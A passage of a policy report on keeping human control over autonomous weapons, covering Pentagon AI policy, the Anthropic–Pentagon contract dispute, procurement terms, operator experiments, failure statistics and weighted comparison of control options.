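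Practice around the directive changed faster than its text. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that requires every Pentagon contract for AI services to permit "any lawful use". This removes the supplier as an additional check, though both reviews remain. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) describes Hegseth's July order to create a single manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems who reports directly to the department's top leadership. By December, the department was also setting deadlines for a planned Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

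Another memo, which Hegseth reissued in corrected form in November, is meant to reform the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Many of these weapons are probably exempt from the senior review already, so the ordinary purchasing process provides most of the scrutiny they get. Some of that process may only add delay, but anyone who shortens it should specify which checks must remain. If a ministry could choose, I would suggest keeping the legal review and the test with a dead link.

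Congress has mostly asked for information. Recent annual defence acts require the department to tell lawmakers when it changes the directive and to report on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. These reports could help lawmakers notice a pattern of exemptions, but the requirements do not give Congress a vote on any particular weapon.

### Writing control into the purchase

A ministry has the most influence over a supplier just before it signs the contract. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2026 report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), points out that states carry out legal obligations and political commitments through what they buy. It argues that procurement can support responsible military AI only if states deliberately design it to do so. Many states are now changing their purchasing rules to get AI faster,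 and a ministry that is already rewriting its standard contract can add control requirements with little extra work.

For the radar-hunting munition, the contract might contain the following terms.

| Term | What the supplier has to do | What it guards against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control requirement in the specification | Deliver a munition that starts no dive after 5 seconds without a link | A factory setting that nobody in the ministry chose |
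| Access to test data | Hand over all results, including failed and abandoned trials | A good average that hides one dangerous kind of error |
| Right to inspect | Let the ministry's engineers examine the software, settings and raw logs | Claims that nobody can check |
| Acceptance test | Pass trials on munitions that the ministry picks from the delivered batch | A hand-built prototype that works better than the product |
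| Notice of changes | Announce every software change and wait for clearance | An update that bypasses the review |

The first term would probably have prevented the strike on the weather radar, and a tester can check it.

A munition that passes acceptance tests may not run the same software as one that a unit launches a year later. To guard against this, the ministry can record a hash of the software it tested and have the launch equipment reject any munition whose software has a different hash. It should also withhold part of the price until the tests are complete. If it has already paid in full and a munition then fails, it may have to either sue the supplier or accept a munition it does not trust.

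All this takes expertise that many buyers lack. According to a SIPRI essay, armed forces are short of AI-literate staff, and suppliers now include start-ups and others outside the traditional arms industry. A start-up may have no experience of military testing and little money to pay for it. A ministry also cannot use its right to inspect if it has no engineer to send. Ministries could share inspectors or hire a testing laboratory, though they would need to check that the laboratory does not depend on the same suppliers for income.

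Buyers also differ in bargaining power. A large buyer can insist on seeing the results of failed trials, while a small state buying 40 munitions from a foreign catalogue may have to accept the standard terms or go without. Even good terms bind only the supplier. The ministry can waive them when it is in a hurry, and a commander can still use the munition in a place that the tests never covered.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

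Suppliers can instead try to bind the user, as Anthropic did with its usage policy for Claude. The dispute that followed is unusually well documented in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave its commercial customers, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. The terms always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

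Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. He accepted that the military, not a private company, makes military decisions, and offered to help the department move to another supplier. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI enables practices that existing law was not written to address.

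The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the law should determine how the armed forces fight. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February, but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. In a later memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael argued that a hostile supplier might disable or alter its model during an operation. He also stated that Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the department call them in real time to request an exception to a restriction. If so, this is the Pentagon's strongest point, since a commander under missile attack can't wait for a company to respond. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

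When Anthropic refused to give way, President Trump ordered federal agencies on 27 February to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that the department would label the company a supply chain risk and that military contractors could no longer do business with it.

Other companies were more accommodating. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours. According to OpenAI's published account, the deal permits all lawful purposes but bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The Pentagon could therefore loosen this limit by changing its own policy. OpenAI also promised technical safeguards, which Amodei reportedly dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo, though the remark proves little because he was describing a competitor. Outsiders have trouble checking any of these arrangements.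 *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes records of the Pentagon's dealings with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic that The Intercept had to sue to obtain.

The courts have split. On 27 August, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the label had no proper basis in the statute Hegseth had used. Joel Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute replied in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the decision discounts the uncertainty that arises when a crucial supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different statute. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear that case, which was still open in November, according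 to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it.

Both cases concern how far the government may go in punishing or excluding a supplier. Nobody disputes that the Pentagon can choose a different one, and neither case will decide whether a supplier should restrict autonomous weapons.

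### Whether a supplier's terms can work as a control

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon suggests that contractual limits can't do much on their own. Anthropic had no other kind. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter a model or shut it down after delivery. The military version recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic had no access to them. If a unit had broken the rule on autonomous weapons, the company would probably have learned of it from a journalist. In the terms that Sterz and colleagues use for human overseers, Anthropic lacked both epistemic access and causal power.

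Suppliers' limits are weaker still because the Pentagon can switch suppliers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September the Pentagon expected to have all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, about seven months after the order. A delay of that length is inconvenient but too short to change the policy. A restriction holds only if every capable supplier insists on it. If five companies could do the work and each had an independent 80% chance of refusing, there would still be a two-thirds chance that at least one accepted.

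A supplier could instead build a limit into the product, for example by making a munition that will not arm without a link. The supplier could enforce this limit without seeing the battlefield. But armed forces have most reason to reject the limits that suppliers can enforce. The buyer can refuse to purchase such a munition, and any limit that the supplier could tighten remotely would endanger the buyer in wartime. Michael's fear that a supplier would switch off its model during an operation was misplaced in Claude's case, because Anthropic had no means of doing so, but it would be reasonable for a weapon that had such a switch.

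Supplier terms seem more useful as a warning. A company that has trained and tested a model often knows more than the buyer about where it fails, so reviewers should see its refusal to support a use as evidence. A ministry could require suppliers to list the uses for which they consider the product unreliable and explain why, and require its own reviewers to respond in writing before approving any of those uses. The supplier would have to be candid about its product's weaknesses, and the ministry would have a few days of extra work. Officials whom a parliament can question would still make the decision, which meets the Pentagon's main objection.

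### Tying the approval to actual use

Legal reviews, senior approval and purchase conditions are all based on how a weapon is expected to be used. A legal reviewer may assume that it will be used in a desert, a senior official that its communications link will work, and a supplier that its operator will be trained. These controls can't show whether those assumptions still hold once the weapon reaches a unit.

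The American directive deals with part of this problem by making commanders responsible for using a weapon in line with its design, testing and approval. They also need the senior officials' approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption. A unit that switched a drone from approval control to autonomous attack could therefore need approval from three officials in Washington. The rule depends on the commander knowing what the original approval covered.

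A ministry can make this easier by issuing each approval as a short list of conditions kept with the weapon. For the munition, the list might specify the software version, the permitted types of radar, the regions, a maximum search time of four hours and the setting that applies if the link is lost. The launch software could check the version, the time and the setting, while staff would have to confirm the radar types and regions under their own names. If a mission falls outside the approved conditions, the commander has to request a new approval or choose another weapon.

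Commanders will sometimes have an urgent reason to go beyond the list, and they might ignore a rule that allows no exceptions. The rule could instead allow exceptions for a single operation, with each one recorded under the name of the officer who granted it and sent automatically to the reviewers. If commanders repeatedly need the same exception, the expected use was wrong, and the reviewers can review the weapon for how units actually use it.

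## Testing the options

An approval that lists conditions is only as reliable as the evidence for them. Before an approval sets a four-hour limit on search time, testers should have watched the munition search for four hours. They should also have cut its communications link to see what it does.

### Six methods, from cheap to expensive

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
| --- | --- | --- |
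| Scenario workshop | Decisions that nobody has made, and disagreements about the law | How often anything goes wrong |
| Process model | Whether the written procedure has a route to launch that skips a check | Whether a tired unit follows the procedure |
| Computer simulation | Rare combinations of events, over millions of missions | Anything the programmers left out |
| Operator experiment in a simulator | How often trained people catch errors and refuse good targets | How they behave under fire or after months of service |
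| Field trial | Whether the real munition, link and crew work together | Rare failures, because flights are few |
| Limited first use | Whether the assumptions hold against a real enemy | Rare failures, and any mistake may cost lives |

It makes sense to use these methods roughly in order, because a fault that participants could find in a morning's workshop might otherwise ruin a week of test flights.

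In a scenario workshop, lawyers, operators and engineers work through an invented military situation. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), published by UNIDIR, contains 29 situations from a fictional war between two states and more from a fictional civil war. One of the situations is a strike on air defences in a city, which is close to the radar-hunting munition's task.

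Each exercise has eight steps. Participants decide what they want to learn, pick a scenario, add their own weapon and rules of engagement, choose one way of using the weapon, and analyse the legal risks. They then change the conditions, compare the results and record what they found. The scenarios deliberately leave out weapon details and national doctrine, and they contain no legal answers.

The sixth step, changing the conditions, would probably have exposed the munition's fault. A facilitator can make the communications link fail in the exercise, and somebody is then likely to ask what the munition does next. According to UNODA, UNIDIR scheduled four such workshops for CCW delegates between 31 August and 3 September 2026, each in a 90-minute slot. But a workshop only produces opinions, so even if all the participants agree that an operator would refuse to attack the weather radar, they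 still don't know whether real operators would refuse.

Process models, such as Verdiesen's Petri nets, are also cheap, since one specialist can build and run them. Computer simulation costs more, because engineers have to model the munition's sensors, the terrain and the enemy. They can then run far more missions than an armed force could fly, and search for the conditions in which the software's behaviour suddenly changes. But successful simulated missions are no evidence of how the software would respond to weather radars if the simulation doesn't include any. Engineers should therefore compare the simulation with some real flights before anyone relies on its figures.

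Field trials include details that simulations tend to simplify, such as a radio that overheats or an operator who can't read the screen in sunlight. They are expensive, so there are few of them. After 30 flights without a failure, the true failure rate could still be almost one in ten.

Limited first use should begin where a mistake would do the least harm, for example against warships far from civilian shipping. It is even safer to fly the munition over the real area without a warhead and record what it would have attacked. The staff can then compare those targets with the ones they would have chosen. One such flight would have revealed the weather radar problem, provided the munition came back or transmitted its record.

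### Comparing approval and veto control in a simulator

The operator experiment deserves the most detail because it measures the human check, while the other methods mostly rely on assumptions about it. The invented design below compares approval control with veto control for a post that handles target nominations from many radar-hunting munitions.

Testers plant wrong target nominations, called seeded errors, to see whether the control catches them. Before the experiment, officers and lawyers agree on which nominations are wrong and leave out cases they can't agree on.

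1. *Participants.* The testers recruit 60 operators from units that would use the munition. Students would be easier to find, but the West Point results suggest that their error rates could be very different.
2. *Training.* Everyone trains on the same console, in a different simulated valley, until their scores stop improving.
3. *Shifts.* Each operator works one shift with approval control and one with veto control, on separate days. Half start with each, so that practice doesn't favour either.
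4. *Workload.* A shift has 250 nominations and lasts just over four hours. They arrive at random, one a minute on average, with occasional bursts of three. The operator also has to answer radio messages and keep track of the munitions' fuel.
5. *Seeded errors.* Five of the 250 nominations are wrong. One might be a civilian radar marked on the map, and another a target that the commander has just cancelled by radio. The software reports high confidence in some of them.
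6. *Communications.* During part of each shift, the link slows down and the camera picture disappears. Two of the five errors fall in this period.

The veto and approval conditions should differ only in what happens when the operator does nothing. The screen, the nominations and the 20-second deadline stay the same. If the deadline passes without a response, the munition attacks under veto control and abandons the target under approval control. If one version also had a better display, nobody could tell whether the display or the type of control caused a difference in the results.

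Testing a completely dead link doesn't require operators, because they can't affect the munition without a link. Engineers can cut the link and observe what the munition does.

Some of these features come from research on robots and cars. *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (2023) trained 20 people in one arena, tested them in another, and had them repeat the same task five times. Participants also dealt with sensor noise and a second task, and filled in a workload questionnaire afterwards. A small pilot of this kind could show how much training operators need before the main experiment. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), which studied partly automated driving, recommends starting from a situation where the person and the machine have conflicting reasons for acting. It also compares what people do with how much control they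 feel they have. This comparison matters because operators who miss half the errors are more worrying if they feel in control than if they know they are missing them.

The main results are the share of attacks on wrong targets that the control stops and the share of attacks on right targets that it stops by mistake. An operator's silence stops an attack only under approval control, so testers should record whether each stop came from a decision or from silence. They should also record response times, late answers and the operator's confidence in each decision.

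### Ability and readiness to say stop

Suppose operators stop 80% of wrong targets under veto control and 90% under approval control. The difference could mean that approval control helps operators tell wrong targets from right ones, or only that it makes them refuse more targets of both kinds. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s to study tasks such as watching a radar screen, separates these explanations.

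The theory assumes that each nomination causes the operator some doubt. Wrong targets usually cause more doubt than right ones, but the two overlap, since an enemy radar can look odd and a civilian one can look convincing. The operator says stop whenever the doubt passes a certain level. *Ability* is how much the doubt caused by wrong targets differs from the doubt caused by right ones. *Readiness* is where the operator sets the level for saying stop. Better information or training can increase ability, while an order to "refuse if you're at all unsure" only lowers that level.

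If doubt follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of target, ability is

d′ = z(share of wrong targets stopped) − z(share of right targets stopped),

where z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of the curve. The position of the line is

c = −½ [z(share of wrong targets stopped) + z(share of right targets stopped)].

A lower c means that the operator is readier to say stop.

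| Result | Wrong targets stopped | Right targets stopped | Ability (d′) | Line (c) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Veto control | 80% | 5% | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Approval control, first possible result | 90% | 11% | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Approval control, second possible result | 90% | 5% | 2.9 | 0.2 |

In the first possible result, approval control has only made the operators more willing to refuse. A commander could probably get the same effect under veto control by telling them to be stricter. In the second result, the operators have become better at distinguishing wrong targets from right ones, perhaps because having to consent made them look more carefully.

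The calculation can also show that operators cannot meet a requirement. The example requirements for this munition were to stop at least 96% of wrong targets and at most 10% of right ones, which takes an ability of about 3.0. Operators with an ability of 2.5 could reach 96% only by also stopping about 23% of the right targets. Telling them to be more or less strict will not close that gap, so the ministry has to improve what the operators know, add a second reviewer with different information, or narrow the target description.

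An operator who never looked at a nomination had no doubt about it to measure. Testers should therefore calculate ability only from active decisions and report missed deadlines alongside it.

### How many errors the experiment needs

With five errors per shift and 60 operators, the experiment has 300 seeded errors for each kind of control. Telling an 80% catch rate from a 90% one takes about 200. That figure gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, and a 5% chance of seeing one if it doesn't. The approximate formula is

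n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates. Here it gives 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196 errors per option.

The other 100 errors are included because one operator's results tend to be alike. Five errors missed by one careless operator are weaker evidence about the console than one error missed by each of five operators. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of errors by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of errors per operator and ρ measures how alike one operator's results are. With five errors per operator and a ρ of 0.1, 300 errors count as about 214 independent ones. Comparing each operator's results under the two controls should help further.

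Small differences take many more errors to detect. Telling 88% from 90% would take slightly more than 3,800 errors per option before any such adjustment, so a ministry should first decide how large a difference would change its choice. False stops are easier to measure because the same shifts contain 49 correct nominations for every wrong one.

### Why seeded errors make operators too alert

Five errors in a four-hour shift are far more than most operators would see in service. If one nomination in 1,000 were wrong, an operator would see one roughly every four shifts. Operators in the experiment soon learn that errors are common and start looking for them, so the catch rate is probably higher than it would be after a month at the front with few errors. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and it also affects people who search luggage for weapons. Much of the effect comes from people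 becoming less willing to act on their doubts, because nearly every doubt turns out to be a false alarm when errors are rare.

Using the natural error rate would avoid this, but the experiment would need 300,000 nominations to produce 300 errors. At one nomination a minute, each kind of control would take 5,000 hours of operator time, compared with 250 hours in the design above.

A cheaper check is to add one shift before the others, with 250 nominations and a single error near the end. Half the operators would use approval control and half would use veto control. This gives sixty errors, one per operator, which is too few to compare the two controls well but enough to estimate the overall catch rate to within about ten percentage points. If operators catch 60% of errors in this shift and 85% in the main shifts, the main result is too optimistic. If they also make fewer false stops in this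 shift, they have probably become less willing to refuse nominations, rather than less able to spot a wrong target.

Even this shift has one error in 250 nominations, four times the assumed service rate, so its catch rate may also be somewhat too high.

### How many clean trials show that failures are rare

Some controls should almost never fail, such as the rule that the munition must not start a dive without a link. If each trial has a chance p of failure, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n clean trials a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 clean trials, or 300 days of flying at ten flights a day.

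A good munition can still miss this standard by chance. If its true failure rate is one in 2,000, half the permitted rate, it has a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. Allowing one failure would take about 4,750 trials, and the ministry has to choose the number of trials before testing starts. Otherwise, a supplier could keep adding trials until the munition passed.

Two independent safeguards can make testing much easier. Suppose the munition has a link check and a separate timer, and the ministry wants both to fail together less than once in 10,000 missions. Testing them together would take 30,000 trials without a joint failure. If their failures are independent, 150 trials of each without a failure would be enough. But those trials can't show that the failures are independent. One flat battery might disable both safeguards, so engineers have to check the design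 for such shared causes.

The trials also have to be independent of each other. Three thousand dives on the same afternoon, at the same range and in the same weather, provide an amount of evidence closer to that of one trial than of 3,000 independent ones.

### What official guidance and research offer

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the American procedures for testing autonomous and AI-enabled systems in realistic conditions of use, known as operational testing. Its most useful rule is that testers, besides sharing one set of test data with developers, must keep a second set that the developers never see. The second set must include unfamiliar examples and allow for erroneous inputs. Testers must also evaluate whether users can predict what the system will do, and whether they notice and react when it does something unexpected. The experiment above measures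 the latter directly.

The manual sets no pass marks, so each programme has to choose its own. It also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (in which software learns by trial and error) until test procedures for them mature. A weapon that relies on either may therefore have little guidance for testing the parts that need it most.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the earlier tests done during development. It recommends adversarial testing and repeated testing as the system changes, but acknowledges that the department's measures for teams of people and autonomous machines are not yet comprehensive or mature. It also warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete or untestable.

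The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends that programme offices keep revising their measures with testers and operators, because good technical scores may not mean good performance in operations. Continued revision could conflict with fixing thresholds before the bids arrive. A reasonable compromise is to revise the measures during development, then freeze both the measures and the thresholds before the trial that decides the purchase.

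Several research groups are trying to develop better measures. *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems* (van Diggelen, Burken and Vince, 2025), from the Dutch applied research organisation TNO, uses repertory grids, an interview technique in which people compare examples and explain how they differ. The technique can reveal what experts mean by control, but not whether a particular console provides it. *Team Metrics* (van Miltenburg, Martin and colleagues) describes TNO's work with the Dutch aerospace centre and the US Air Force on monitoring teams that fly several drones.

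DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has a programme called ASIMOV that aims to measure how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. A difficulty scale would help testers avoid passing a weapon on easy cases alone. The scale would contain value judgements, so a ministry that used it should check whose values it reflects.

### How tests mislead

*Familiar terrain* makes software look better than it is. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a system trained in many environments but validated only in temperate Europe. Each round of adjustments may fit the system more closely to the test range and make it worse elsewhere. The sign of this is that the system scores higher on the developer's data than on data or terrain the developer has never seen. If the test report names only one site, nobody has checked for this difference.

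Cooperative opponents in a trial jam the link at the agreed time and park their decoys where the plan puts them. A report with no surprises is a warning sign that this happened, so reviewers should ask whether the people playing the enemy could choose their own methods and whether they ever won.

If the software changes after the test, the results describe an earlier version. The ministry can detect the change by comparing the hash of the delivered software with the hash in the test report. It can't repeat 3,000 flights after every monthly update, but computers can replay recorded sensor data through the new version overnight. If the new version's output differs in some cases, the ministry can fly those cases again.

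Testers who answer to the programme have a reason to explain failures away. If one trial in 3,001 fails, the failure rate could be as high as 1.6 in 1,000. If the tester declares the failed trial invalid because of "range problems", leaving 3,000 trials without a failure, the munition passes the one-in-1,000 standard. Reviewers can compare the number of trials planned with the number reported, and ask who decided to exclude each missing one. They should also check whether anyone changed a pass mark after seeing the results.

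### The Pentagon's shrinking test office

The United States addresses this last problem through DOT&E, which reports to the defense secretary and Congress rather than to the programmes it checks. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals that included malfunctioning M16 rifles in Vietnam and failed tests of the Sergeant York air-defence gun.

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff and drop any work that the law did not require. Senator Warren's office (2026), citing the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reports that authorized civilian posts fell from 126 to 30. The office has since regained some posts, and those listed in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 45 by January 2026. The office oversaw 265 programmes in 2024 and 173 in 2025, although GAO notes that several factors contributed to the drop.

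Hegseth predicted in his memo that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. GAO accepts that they streamlined some processes, but it found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Staff also lost access to a central store of test data for about two months.

Coverage is thinnest for weapons that the Pentagon buys quickly. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that by February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on one fast purchasing route, even though it had received $10.6 million in 2024 to expand that work. An autonomous weapon on that route could reach troops without any independent office checking its tests.

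Outsiders can also see less, because the office removed its public annual reports from its website. Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the removal led members of Congress to demand an explanation. POGO (2026), a watchdog group, has archived the old reports, but that doesn't replace new ones. Foreign buyers of American weapons lose a source of independent evidence too. They may have to pay for their own trials, or secure a contractual right to the full results and to the name of whoever had the power to fail the weapon.

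## Comparing the options and choosing

Tests rarely show that one option is best on every measure. In trials of the radar-hunting munition, operators might catch the most errors, limits set before launch might cost the least, and a monitor might be the only control that can still stop a dive after the link fails. The ministry has to decide how much weight to give each result.

The comparison should cover whole packages of controls, because most of these controls can be used together. In *Governing autonomous weapon systems*, Chavannes, Klonowska and Sweijs surveyed the proposed forms of oversight across a weapon's life and found most of them complementary. The comparison also needs a baseline. GAO's *AOA Process Reliability Assessment*, a checklist for comparing alternatives, treats having one as a mark of a credible study. Here the baseline would be whatever the force uses against radars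 today, such as piloted aircraft.

### Thresholds that remove options

The ministry first drops every option that misses one of its minimum thresholds. This protects the legal duties and saves work. *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, guidance from the Pentagon's Defense Acquisition University (DAU), lets a study team stop examining an option once analysis shows it is infeasible.

Thresholds can make small differences look decisive. If operators stop 95% of 300 seeded errors, their true rate could be from about 92% to 97%, so the trial can't establish whether they meet a 96% threshold. The ministry should decide before the trial whether a result just below the threshold means rejection or a longer trial.

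A threshold can also reject a useful part of a good package. On its own, a monitor that stops 20% of wrong targets would fail the 96% threshold, but it might raise a package from 95% to 96%. People can also rig a threshold. A limit of three operators, for example, sounds like a neutral staffing rule but could exclude every option with round-the-clock human control.

An option that passes the thresholds can still raise a legal question. The law requires attackers to take feasible precautions, so if two options pass and one would clearly harm fewer civilians, lawyers should ask whether the ministry has a good reason to choose the other.

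### Weighted scoring

The team ranks the remaining options by weighted scoring. It scores each option from 0 to 100 on each criterion, multiplies each score by that criterion's weight, and adds the results. The weights add up to 100%.

Suppose two versions of the munition have passed every threshold. Operators watch every dive of the "watched" version. The "confined" version needs fewer people because it flies only over areas without civilian radars. The scores are illustrative.

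| Option | Lawful engagements kept | Staff and money | Evidence left | Total with weights 40/30/30 | Total with weights 40/40/20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watched | 80 | 30 | 90 | 68 | 62 |
| Confined | 60 | 90 | 50 | 66 | 70 |

Moving two points of weight from evidence to staff and money produces a tie, and moving ten reverses the ranking. An official who prefers the confined version could easily justify a two-point shift, and nobody reading only the final total would notice it.

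GAO therefore wants the customer to set and explain the weights before the analysis begins. In the British government guidance *Use of MCDA in options appraisal of economic cases*, the team instead scores the options and checks the scores with stakeholders before it assigns weights. This order makes sense too, because a weight is only meaningful if people know how far apart the options are. If one munition costs $14 million over its life and the other $15 million, and the team scores them 100 and 0 on cost, a heavy weight on cost lets a trivial difference decide the outcome. The companion page, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, recommends "swing weighting", in which people weight each criterion by how much the step from the worst option to the best matters.

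A ministry can get both benefits by showing the people who set the weights the range on each criterion but not which option is at which end. It should then publish the change in weights that would reverse the result. With a two-point margin, the scores have not really settled the matter, so officials should defend their choice in words.

The worst misuse of scoring is to score legal duties alongside other criteria, so an option that fails a legal threshold should stay excluded whatever its total score.

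### Cost per wrongful engagement avoided

Cost-effectiveness analysis divides the extra cost of a control by the number of wrongful engagements it prevents. It is useful because it shows where additional spending would prevent the most wrongful engagements.

Suppose the munitions nominate 1,000 targets a year, of which 20 are wrong. Tighter limits cost $0.4 million a year and stop 75% of the wrong targets. Live operators cost $2 million a year and stop 80%. If the two fail independently and the link always works, tighter limits alone would miss 5 wrong targets a year, live operators alone would miss 4, and both together would miss 1.

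| Order of purchase | First control | Second control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits, then operators | 15 avoided, about $27,000 each | 4 avoided, $500,000 each |
| Operators, then limits | 16 avoided, $125,000 each | 3 avoided, about $133,000 each |

The operators cost $125,000 per wrongful engagement avoided if the analyst counts them first and $500,000 if last. Someone who wants to cut the operators has a reason to count them last, so the analyst should show both orders, along with the cost and result of the full package.

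The cost per wrongful engagement avoided can also be misleading. A control looks like better value on an error-prone weapon, because there are more errors to prevent, so a supplier could improve the figure by starting with worse software. The ratio also counts a strike on an empty weather station the same as a strike on a school. If the force rarely uses the munition, the ratio becomes very high, even though the operators are just as necessary when it is used.

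This method puts independent monitoring at the greatest disadvantage because monitoring stops nothing during an attack, though it can prevent similar errors afterward. If a hidden fault causes one wrongful engagement a month, and monitoring at $0.4 million a year reveals it after one month instead of six, monitoring avoids five wrongful engagements at $80,000 each. That estimate depends heavily on how often such faults occur, which nobody knows in advance. When a team can't quantify a benefit, GAO asks it to explain why, which is better than entering a zero.

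The ratio is most useful for choosing between improvements once an option has met the legal thresholds. It should never be used to argue that meeting those thresholds costs too much.

### A base gun and a long-range munition

The table applies the nine criteria to two very different weapons. One is a gun that defends a base against fast drones. It could mistakenly fire on friendly drones and aircraft, and its operator can veto its fire over a cable. The other is the munition in the valley, which is also under veto control, but its radio link is down for 30% of the munition's target nominations.

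All the numbers are illustrative. Each cell lists the gun's value first and the munition's second, and the percentages are for each control working alone with a live link.

| Criterion | Live human control | Limits before launch | Run-time monitor | Independent monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong targets stopped | 20% / 80% | 90% / 75% | 80% / 20% | 0% / 0% |
| Right targets stopped | 1% / 5% | 2% / 4% | 2% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
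| Time | Usually too late / 3 seconds to spare | No delay / no delay | Under a second / under a second | Acts afterwards / acts afterwards |
| Without a link | Rare, because of the cable / stops nothing | Still work / still work | Still works / still works and can forbid the dive | Can collect the log later / loses what was not sent |
| Staff | 5 / 5 | 1 / 3 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 2 |
| Main weakness to interference | Overload / jamming | Imitation of hostile flight paths / bad map data | False radar data / false position data | Withheld files / withheld files |
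| Evidence left | Screen recording / recording until the link fails | Signed settings / signed settings | Full log / only what it sent | Sealed copy / sealed copy of what arrived |
| Checkability by outsiders | Needs crew trials / needs crew trials | Easy / needs a check against maps | Easy / easy | Depends on who appoints the monitor, for both |
| Cost per year | $0.6m / $2m | $0.1m / $0.4m | $0.3m / $0.5m | $0.2m / $0.4m |

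Approval control is unworkable for the gun. The operator has 10 seconds for a check that takes 24, so requiring consent would let most fast drones through. Veto control is still possible but adds little. The limits provide most of the protection, because the base can close its airspace and agree on routes for friendly aircraft. The monitor is far more useful here than on the munition because it can detect friendly identification signals. If they fail independently, the limits, monitor and veto together would stop 98.4% of wrong targets and 4.9% of right ones. A base that tolerates at most 5% false stops could accept that rate, but not a much higher one, since a false stop may let a drone hit a barracks.

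For the munition, the operator is worth the money, because the operator usually has time to look at a map and "radar in this valley" is a looser target description than "fast object flying at the base". The monitor can't distinguish a civilian radar from an enemy one, so by itself it prevents few attacks on wrong targets. Its most important job is to block the dive when the link is dead, since the operator's main weakness is dependence on that link. With a working link, the package stops 96% of attacks on wrong targets and 9.7% of attacks on right ones, which narrowly meets the example requirements.

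Independent monitoring belongs in both packages, but each needs different equipment. An inspector can copy the gun's log the next morning because the gun stays on the base. The munition destroys itself and any log on board, so the ministry has to either pay for it to transmit its data before the dive or accept a gap in the record.

### What two controls miss together

Those package figures come from multiplying miss rates. The gun's limits miss 10% of wrong targets and its monitor misses 20%, so together they miss 10% × 20% = 2%, provided that a miss by one doesn't make a miss by the other more likely. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same rule for information security and criticizes the fact that everyone recommends layers without saying what a layer is worth.

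Suppose instead that a single cause defeats both controls in 5% of cases. The gun's limits and monitor might both use the base radar, for example, and the radar might sometimes give a friendly aircraft the wrong speed and height. If *a* and *b* are the overall miss rates and *s* is the share of cases where the shared cause defeats both, the joint miss rate is

*s* + (*a* − *s*)(*b* − *s*) / (1 − *s*).

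With *a* = 10%, *b* = 20% and *s* = 5%, about 5.8% of wrong targets would get past both controls. That is about 58 in every 1,000 instead of 20, even though separate tests of each control would give the same results as before.

Reducing either control's miss rate barely lowers the rate at which both miss. Cutting the monitor's miss rate from 20% to 10% lowers the joint rate only to 5.3%, because a shared cause still makes both miss in 5% of cases. Giving the monitor its own camera reduces those shared failures to 1% of cases and lowers the joint rate to 2.7%, even if the monitor still misses 20% overall.

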